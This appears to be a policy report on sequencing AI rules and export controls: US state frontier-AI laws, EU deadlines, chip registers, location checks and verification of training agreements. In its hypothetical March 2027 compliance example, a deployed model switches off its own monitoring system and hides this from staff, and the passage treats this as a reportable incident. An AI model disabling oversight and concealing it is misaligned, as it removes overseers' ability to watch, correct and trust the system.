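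Technologies on the same list do not automatically share definitions, though. China's draft exempts AI technology that is already public and treats some biomedical licensing more leniently. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find no such relief for solar technology, where the controls extend to production equipment. A company working in two of these fields would have to learn two sets of exceptions from the same announcement.

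The worst drawback is slowness, mainly because states have to agree. China wrote its draft alone, and according to 玉渊谭天, officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and kept adjusting the AI parameters for months as the industry changed. A consensus body could hardly do that, because each new number would reopen negotiations.

The other weakness is in the technical parameters that define what is controlled. The National Law Review reports that the latest EU update doubled the power threshold for one common class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts. A 1.5-kilowatt laser has the same power under either threshold, and any competent laboratory can measure it. The Chinese draft tests whether a model ranks in the top ten, which depends on rivals' latest releases and on which ranking the official consults. Because the test applies at the time of export, a company could need a licence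 in March but not in June for an identical file. However, a ranking keeps pace with the frontier without an amendment.

China's formal dual-use list shows the same difficulty in a small way. From 29 December 2026 it will cover legged robots, according to IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). A walking robot will need a licence if, for example, it can jump at least 60 centimetres or run at 20 kilometres an hour. The list will also cover systems for training AI models specially designed for legged robots, but with no performance threshold, apparently because officials had no figures to use for the software.

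Attaching AI software to a recognisable system is the most workable way to list it, and SIPRI proposes something close to this. It suggests new entries, at Wassenaar or in the EU, for specific sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition, with parameters in the software and technology controls that make training data and models easier to classify. For example, an entry might cover systems that identify faces above a stated accuracy on a fixed set of photographs. A model built for such a system would count as software specially designed for a listed item. SIPRI also wants governments to specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, because no international agreement yet does so.

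This would help with the surveillance company that trains its own model, but would do little about a general model that can also recognise faces. It would also be harder to enforce than controls on cameras because, as SIPRI notes, authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a software transfer.

Chips, chipmaking tools and narrow AI systems belong on shared lists, preferably through the EU's faster process for as long as Russia can block changes at Wassenaar. General-purpose models need a rule that one authority can amend within weeks, and governments should not wait for a list entry before issuing it. Wassenaar's next plenary is due in December 2026. An AI proposal that misses it could not win approval before December 2027 and, at the EU's recent pace, would bind a Danish exporter in about November 2028.

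## What the order of rules means for compliance

A new Wassenaar entry on AI could bind European exporters in November 2028 at the earliest. By then, large American developers will have worked under state AI laws for almost three years. Many of them also have customers, staff or data centres abroad, so they have to consider export controls too. Depending on which duties arrive first, a company can reuse some of the work it did for one set of rules to comply with the other.

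### The AI laws and their dates

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models, and all three use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

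The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has applied since January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they test for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

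New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), moved the start date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to register and share the regulator's costs. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

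The Illinois law, SB 315, starts on the same day as New York's and is the only one of the three to require annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and the safety frameworks don't begin until January 2028.

In the European Union, duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The AI Office, which supervises these models, has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the AI Act, but National Law Review confirms that it did not change the general-purpose duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions.

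| Law | Already in force | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frameworks, transparency reports and 15-day incident reports, since January 2026 | Yearly review of the thresholds, with the first due by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | None of the main duties | Frameworks, registration and 72-hour incident reports from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Disclosure statements and 72-hour incident reports from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
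| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | No postponement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None of the main duties | 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026; August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices |

### Which work serves both systems

Export controls mostly concern who receives an item. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* lists the main tasks for companies that export advanced chips: screening customers and their affiliates, finding out who owns them, checking the end user, and keeping records for at least five years. The United States deleted its list entry for model weights in November 2026, so a model itself would be controlled mainly through a catch-all rule or a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic.

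| Task | State AI laws | Export controls | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Large developers test for dangerous abilities and publish summaries | Officials may want evidence of abilities and safeguards | Test results and records of training compute |
| Records | Five years for unredacted originals; longer for Illinois audits | At least five years | One archive |
| Security of weights | Frameworks cover theft of unreleased weights | Controlled weights need a licence before they reach foreigners | Access logs, if they show nationality |
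| Identity checks | None on users | Customers, their owners and sometimes staff | Very little |
| Incident reports | 72 hours or 15 days | Depends on the licence or agreement | The description of what happened |

Testing is the compliance work that carries over best between AI-specific rules and export controls. The two systems were once closer, as the abandoned control on model weights shows. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, that control used a threshold of 10^26 operations and counted fine-tuning, as the state laws do. A developer could therefore have used one record of training compute to check whether either applied. Biden's revoked executive order used the same figure.

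Identity checks hardly carry over, because none of the three state laws requires a developer to identify its users, let alone determine their nationality.

The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Under all three state laws, theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though export officials would probably consider it a disaster.

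### A release in March 2027

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in all three states on 1 March 2027. The developer has already registered in New York, filed its disclosure statement in Illinois and published its safety framework. It posts a transparency report on release day that includes summaries of its risk assessments. This one report can satisfy all three laws if the summaries are machine-readable, which only Illinois requires.

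The company also uses the model to maintain its own software. At 10:00 on Wednesday 10 March, engineers discover that the model has been switching off the system that monitors it and hiding this from staff. Nobody is hurt, but this is still a critical safety incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The engineers have good reason to believe both conditions are met.

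| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 March, 10:00 | Warning to a suitable authority, such as the police, but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Saturday 13 March, 10:00 | 72-hour reports to New York's AI office and, in Illinois, to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Thursday 25 March | 15-day report to California's Office of Emergency Services |

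All three states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, so the company can write one report and send it to all three by Saturday. California's extra 12 days are useful mainly for amending that report. If the model is also on sale in Europe, the EU's reporting duties for the largest models may apply too.

The company should keep its test results, compute records and access logs, since both state regulators and export officials may ask for them. If it publishes a document with redactions, state laws require it to keep the unredacted version for five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to keep audit reports longer, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. If the company retires this model in March 2031, it has to keep the audit reports until March 2036. The simplest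 policy is probably to keep everything for the longest required period.

### A licence requirement before or after release

Suppose the Commerce Department sends the company a letter requiring an export licence for the model. If the letter arrives on 1 February, a month before release, the company can postpone the launch or limit it to customers whose identity it has checked. It can also support a licence application with the test results it must already summarise for the states. The company loses some sales, but it doesn't have to withdraw a service from any customer because the model hasn't been released yet.

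Something like this happened in June 2026, though without a formal order. Mayer Brown reports that on the day Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions on Anthropic, another developer released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step.

A letter that arrives after release is much more disruptive, as Anthropic found when it had to switch off two models for everyone. In our example, suppose the letter arrives at 17:00 on Thursday 11 March and covers foreign employees. The New York and Illinois incident reports are due 41 hours later, and neither law pauses the deadline for an export order. Any foreign engineers on the incident team lose access to the model they are investigating. Lutnick took 14 days to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff. On that timetable, the engineers would regain access on 25 March, the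 day California's report is due.

If the company's new safeguards amount to a substantial modification of the model, it must publish another transparency report by the time it returns to the market. It must also publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with reasons.

Controls that arrive after deployment can give companies more time than the 90 minutes Anthropic had. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that the November chip rule gives existing data centres 90 days to get any licences they now need. Qualifying shipments already on their way have until 21 December to arrive under the old rules. For a compliance department, the time allowed probably matters more than whether the AI rule or the export control came first.

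### What each order costs

All three state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. New York and Illinois raise the cap to $3 million for later violations, and can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current disclosure statement.

These figures are a poor guide to the cost of obeying the rules, which is mostly staff, tests and auditors. Companies also pay the two states' administrative fees. If New York's office cost a hypothetical $10 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would pay $2 million.

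Claims about the overall burden often lack numbers, even when they are plausible. For example, BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule would have been too burdensome for some companies, and Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, argues that military technical standards should match civilian ones as far as possible to keep compliance costs down.

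The number of filings is a rough measure of the duplication. On the default schedule, a large developer sends each of the three states four summaries of internal risk a year, or 12 in all. If the states accept the same text, the developer has to write only four.

A shutdown can cost far more than a fine. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day. One day without sales would therefore cost it more than the maximum fine for a first violation, and 18 days would cost about $25 million. The loss would be smaller if the company had other models to sell, and larger if customers left for good.

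National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron raised this last danger at the G7 summit in June, warning that an American off switch would also damage American AI companies. It adds that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. The June order explains little of that share, since Chinese models are also cheaper.

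In California, AI-specific rules came first. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence that later regulation will need. The events of June were a rough test of whether this also prepares companies for export controls, because SB 53 had by then been in force for more than five months. Anthropic had plenty of test results to show officials, and the controls ended after 18 days. SB 53 may not deserve much credit, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law also hadn't given Anthropic any reason to build a system for telling foreign users from American ones.

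An early AI rule could fill this gap by requiring identity checks for the most sensitive functions. These checks would reduce users' privacy and convenience somewhat, so they would be hard to justify for ordinary chatbot use.

When general controls come first, they can demand something that no developer has the systems to do, such as checking every user's nationality. AI-specific rules can have the same problem. Cooley explains that the EU's high-risk duties were due to start before the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were ready. The EU postponed the duties by 16 months, but the postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent the money 16 months early, which left them worse off than companies that had gambled on a delay.

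New York and Illinois come fairly close to testing simultaneous adoption, at least for AI rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that their definitions are nearly identical to each other's and California's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the extra year before the Illinois audits gives developers time to work out how to combine their compliance programmes.

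Adopting rules at the same time saves much less work when their definitions differ, as they will for DNA suppliers that have to follow both California's screening rules and the newer federal ones. The New York and Illinois laws take effect six weeks after the November chip rule did, but they count training operations, while the chip rule uses processing performance. A developer with data centres abroad might have to register in New York by 1 January and obtain an export licence by about 17 February, using different figures for each. It may also need to collect information about its customers' customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre won't provide this information, the chip supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

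The state laws make some provision for later federal rules. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal rule must also require independent audits. These clauses let a state act first without making companies report twice later. An ordinary export licence wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require comparable incident reporting.

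Companies would probably have the lowest compliance costs if testing and reporting duties came first and export controls followed with a few months' notice. The government can't promise notice in an emergency, so developers of the most capable models have good reason to build identity checks before anyone requires them.

### Smaller firms, universities and open-weight developers

The state AI laws spare smaller companies most of the work. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million only has to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and, where the state requires it, protect whistleblowers. The civil penalties for missing reports apply only to large developers. Export controls have no revenue threshold, so a ten-person company needs the same licence as a large one but has fewer people to apply for it. Small firms would therefore be burdened more if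 general controls came first.

This leniency may not last. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds. It has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

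New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. California and Illinois have no such exemption, but few universities are likely to train a model with 10^26 operations. Export controls could affect universities more, because the deemed-export rule covers foreign students. A university with no duties under the AI laws might still have to check the nationality of everyone in a laboratory.

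The state laws treat publishing weights as deployment, so a frontier developer that publishes its weights must file the same reports as one that sells access, but export controls generally don't cover published weights. Incident reporting is harder for open-weight developers because they can't see what people do with downloaded models. They might first hear of an incident from a newspaper, and the 72-hour reporting period would start only then.

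Many smaller companies adapt published models instead of training large ones. The abandoned weights control allowed for this by exempting a closed model built on published weights if the additional training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. A medical software company could therefore have taken a published model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and added roughly 3 × 10^25 more without needing a licence for the adapted model. The California and New York rules don't cover such a company either, because they count someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold.

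## How the order of controls affects verification

California and New York know how much computing power a developer has used mainly because the developer tells them, and they can fine a company that lies. Governments can't fine each other. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each would want its own evidence that the other was complying. Gathering and judging that evidence is called verification. It depends partly on records that take years to build up, such as records of where a country's AI chips are. If nobody starts those records in time, an agreement may be impossible to verify.

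### Which technologies states have managed to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why states have agreed to limit some dual-use weapons technologies but not others.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it from the technology's physical features, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour and a freighter doesn't, so spies can tell them apart from a distance. When spies can't tell military and civilian versions apart that way, inspectors need a closer look.

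*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, judged by its range of uses and cost per unit. An inspection can do more damage at a drone factory than at a nuclear plant, because the inspector might learn about many other weapons and commercial products, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant learns mostly about nuclear matters.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies as high or low on each scale. Some changed over time, which gives 29 cases:

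| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements in both | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements in half, some with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. One agreement, without inspections |

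Long-range rockets are the most persuasive case because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American officials stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits in the SALT talks.

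The study covers every technology that fits its definition of a weapon, which guards against picking convenient examples. But Vaynman and Volpe presumably knew how each negotiation had ended when they scored the technology, and many other things affect whether rivals reach a deal.

### Biotechnology, chips and training runs

Vaynman and Volpe score biotechnology as hard to distinguish throughout its history, because the same laboratory can study a disease or prepare it as a weapon. Since 1953 it has had few uses as a weapon but many in the civilian economy. They put it in the worst group, which fits the lack of inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Chemical technology gets identical scores, but they place it with nuclear technology because chemical companies had fewer secrets to lose and eventually accepted inspections. This explanation is sensible, but the scores alone would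 not have predicted the difference.

Vaynman and Volpe's study excludes chips because they are components. But in a quick scoring of excluded technologies, the two rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They expect the same of AI and think states might do better to agree on behaviour than on capabilities.

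Hickey (2024) applies the framework to the general-purpose models behind chatbots in *The GPT Dilemma*. Hickey agrees that these models are highly integrated and fairly hard to distinguish, but finds that this varies with the stage of development. Of the inputs to a model, computing power is the most promising for telling uses apart, although the same chips can run both climate models and military simulations.

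A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of the problem because inspectors would check how large a run was, not what it was for, as under MIRI's draft treaty. This would move AI training towards the group that contains warships and aircraft, where agreements are fairly common but states restrict inspections to protect other secrets. The limit works only while the size of a run is a reasonable guide to danger.

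### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. The access that proves a state isn't cheating may also show its rival where to attack or what the state can build. In the paper's model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. For an agreement to hold, the monitoring state must see enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that it would gain by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

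Cheating is unprofitable if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret effort in a given period, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and k is the effort's cost. G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being punished. S is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater stands to lose, and δ discounts the future.

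Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must have at least an 11% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection almost triples, to 31%. So the faster a secret effort can succeed, the closer the monitoring has to be. No agreement works if the access that monitoring requires exceeds what the inspected state can safely allow.

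Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because their spies could check compliance without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the SALT agreements to better monitoring from outside, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. The difference matters for the order of AI controls. If better monitoring mattered most, governments should develop monitoring tools early. If the change in the weapons mattered most, governments should also influence how companies build chips, for example by requiring chips to support location checks before millions of chips without that ability are in use.

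### A monitored training agreement, step by step

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and let a joint technical office monitor them. Undeclared runs above the threshold would be illegal. The agreement would not cap what either country could build, only give the other some warning. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, it might work like this:

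1. *Chip inventory.* Each country lists its advanced AI chips, with their locations and owners. The joint office compares the lists with sales records and other evidence.
2. *Declaration.* Before a developer starts a run above the threshold, its government reports the site, the number of chips and the expected total of operations.
3. *Usage records.* The data centre keeps tamper-evident records of how much its chips have computed, and the office checks them against the declaration.
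4. *Challenge inspection.* If the evidence doesn't match, the office asks for access to the site, under agreed limits on what inspectors may see.

The chip inventory has to come first because usage records from declared data centres don't cover chips that nobody listed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that rules should come first, then enforcement, then verification, since auditors need a rule to check against. This is right for audits, but governments can list chips before they agree on any AI rule, and the same list will work whether they later set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

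The time available for each step depends on the number of chips:

time = total operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed used)

The November chip rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 units of processing performance. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or 16,000 units per chip. The units are calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. With 16-bit numbers, each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average 40% of that speed.

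Ten thousand chips then perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations per second. They take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, about 289 days, to reach 10^26 operations, while a hundred thousand chips take about 29 days. The last column below applies MIRI's estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach the same capability two years later |
|---|---|---|
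| 750 | 10.6 years | 14 months |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 32 days |
| 15,000 | 193 days | 21 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 150,000 | 19 days | 2 days |

If the two governments took six weeks to arrange a challenge inspection, a secret training run on 10,000 chips would still be at an early stage, but one on 100,000 chips would already be over. Daley notes that an agreement provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after somebody has finished and copied the model.

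### How an early register limits what someone could hide

Suppose exporters send a country 500,000 advanced chips a year. A register starts with the first shipment, and after three years officials can account for 99% of the 1.5 million chips, leaving 15,000 missing. Even if a single secret project had all the missing chips, it would need 193 days to reach 10^26 operations, which gives other governments some time to notice.

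If the register starts only after those three years, officials have to reconstruct the sales from old invoices, and some of the resellers have closed. If they find 90% of the chips, 150,000 are missing, and a secret project that had all of them could finish in 19 days. Both percentages are invented. These are also worst cases, because real missing chips would be scattered among many owners and some would be broken. But inspectors have to plan for the worst case, and an early register makes it much less severe.

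Smuggling widens the gap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The chips in one shipment of 10,000 could complete the 289-day run described above.

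### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check can show that a chip is still roughly where it should be. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets its answer four milliseconds after sending the signal. In that time a signal can travel at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow answer is ambiguous, because a busy network also causes delays.

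The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a condition of export. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. A location check would qualify, and so would regular audits at the data centre or confirmation from a reliable company that it still has every chip. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It would not have to require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely.

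The original Senate bill allowed only 180 days and specifically required location verification. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved its version in March 2026, a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. By November the Senate's defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland notes that congressional leaders cleared the act and two other chip measures for the final defence bill in early December, but Congress still has to pass that bill. If it becomes law this month and keeps the one-year deadline, the rule is due around the end of 2027.

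An agreement with China would therefore have only a partial register of chips. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place. It also wouldn't cover Chinese-designed chips, which American export controls may have helped promote. Chips already abroad might not need a mechanism until somebody moves or resells them.

On 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia told cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio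 per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no timetable, and that knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it.

Other governments can collect useful records too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Power records help because full power draw would cast doubt on an operator's claim that its data centre is half empty.

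### Do a rival's controls make it harder to agree on inspections?

The case for an early register depends on China later cooperating with it. But its records of where Chinese companies use American chips would also help American officials cut off those companies' supply. That would give China a reason to hide chips even if it had no secret training run.

Iraq is the closest precedent. Coe and Vaynman report that it suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war in 2003.

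*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

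A state may still accept inspection by a rival if it gains from proving its compliance. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but Vaynman and Volpe find that they also saw inspections as a way to prove to Moscow that they weren't building a bomb. Export controls could add an incentive, since Washington could offer to relax them in return for access. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book in which Vaynman argues that leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible.

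Inspections imposed by force are a poor substitute for inspections a country agrees to. After the First World War, the Allies used the Treaty of Versailles to inspect about 7,000 German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. According to Vaynman and Volpe, one firm still produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Nobody could impose even this level of inspection on China.

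None of these cases involves chip controls, but together they suggest that a register is likely to discourage cooperation if one country runs it and uses it to enforce sanctions on the other. This is a reason to change the register rather than delay it. The United States could record its own large clusters in the same format and offer to exchange totals. It could also promise not to use information from the joint office to enforce export controls, though Beijing would probably want more than a promise.

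### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley stresses that each figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept and how much spying to risk, not a scientific calculation. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

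Daley argues that with AI, better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that finds a prohibited training run in usage records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing capacity is. The inspected state responds by releasing less data, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows again.

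Opponents of an agreement can always think of another way to cheat on it. During the nuclear test-ban debate, they pointed out that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly object by citing any hidden computing cluster that might exist.

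Daley proposes a plausible mechanism but does not measure its strength. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access needed to detect cheating and the access an inspected state can safely give. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe level falls faster than the needed level. Satellites seem to have helped arms control during the Cold War because states could use them to count missile silos without entering a base, but usage records from a data centre reveal more than a silo count does.

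Daley suggests designing the records so that inspectors can confirm compliance while learning as little else as possible. Researchers have reduced this extra disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state. Daley also assumes that both countries want warning. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival warning.

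The later history of the test ban is more encouraging, because governments were able to share technical work before they agreed on the politics. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI developers won't wait two decades, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The exercises could begin alongside the chip register, and neither needs a treaty.

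### What a count of training operations misses

Efficiency gains create the largest gap in verification. At the rate of improvement MIRI gives, a developer two years from now could match a model trained at today's threshold while using too little computing power to have to declare the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the threshold whenever tests show that a model has matched earlier performance with less computing power. But a lower threshold covers more developers, and monitoring them exposes more secrets.

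Some capability gains come after training, when a model uses more computing power on each problem. A company with 100,000 chips running at the same 40% of peak speed could use about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day for this, without any training run to declare. Developers can also split one training run among several companies or countries, and the joint office must then work out which pieces belong together.

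The chip inventory still helps here, because all this work needs chips, but its value also declines. At MIRI's rate, about 120 chips could do in four years what 10,000 can do today, in the same number of days. A register that loses track of 10,000 chips out of a million would be fairly useful now but close to useless by then. Governments that want to verify a training limit would do better to start a rough register in 2027 than a precise one in 2030.

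## Negotiating technologies separately or together

China has little reason to open its chip records to foreign inspectors without getting something in return. It might do so in exchange for looser American export controls, but the two governments would then have to negotiate over AI and chips together. Scholars use the term "issue linkage" for negotiating two or more subjects as one bargain.

### The arithmetic of linkage

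The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the basic argument for linking issues in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). A proposal can benefit two countries taken together and still fail because one of them loses by it. The winner could pay the loser to accept, but governments rarely like to buy agreement with cash. They can instead compensate the loser by adding another issue on which it comes out ahead.

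In the table, states A and B are discussing a limit on AI training and access to chips. The units are arbitrary.

| Agreement | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| AI limit alone | +3 | −1 |
| Chip access alone | −1 | +3 |
| AI limit and chip access | +2 | +2 |
| Laboratory inspections alone | +1 | −4 |
| All three | +3 | −2 |

B would refuse the AI limit alone and A would refuse the chip deal alone, but both would accept the two together. Suppose A's parliament insists on adding inspections of biological laboratories, which are worth 1 to A but which B strongly opposes. The larger package would still give the two states a combined gain of 1, but B would lose 2 and reject it, so A would also lose the AI limit, which is worth 3 to it.

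James Sebenius, who worked on the American delegation to the Law of the Sea talks, explains in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue to a negotiation can create room for agreement or destroy it. The resulting treaty shows both effects. It combined rules on navigation, fishing and deep seabed mining, which gave most countries something they wanted. The Reagan administration liked the navigation rules but objected to the mining rules, and refused to sign in 1982.

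Linkage also affects whether a deal lasts. After signing both agreements, B could gain 1 by secretly ignoring the AI limit. If A would respond by cutting off chips, B risks losing 3, so B can expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below a third. But a dispute over chips could then also end an AI limit that was working.

States also have reasons to misreport their figures. Once B learns that A will make concessions for an AI limit, B can exaggerate what it would lose under the limit, or raise a grievance it doesn't much care about in order to get a concession for dropping it.

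The order of signing matters too. Suppose A asks B to accept the AI limit now in return for a promise of chips later. B gives up 1 unit immediately for chips worth 3, but once A has its limit, A can only lose by keeping its promise. B should agree only if it thinks the chance of A delivering is more than a third. A long wait reduces the value of the offer further, since at a discount rate of 5% a year, 3 units arriving in 21 years are worth about 1.08 today. B would then barely gain even if A were certain to deliver.

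### Britain's proposal to take biology first

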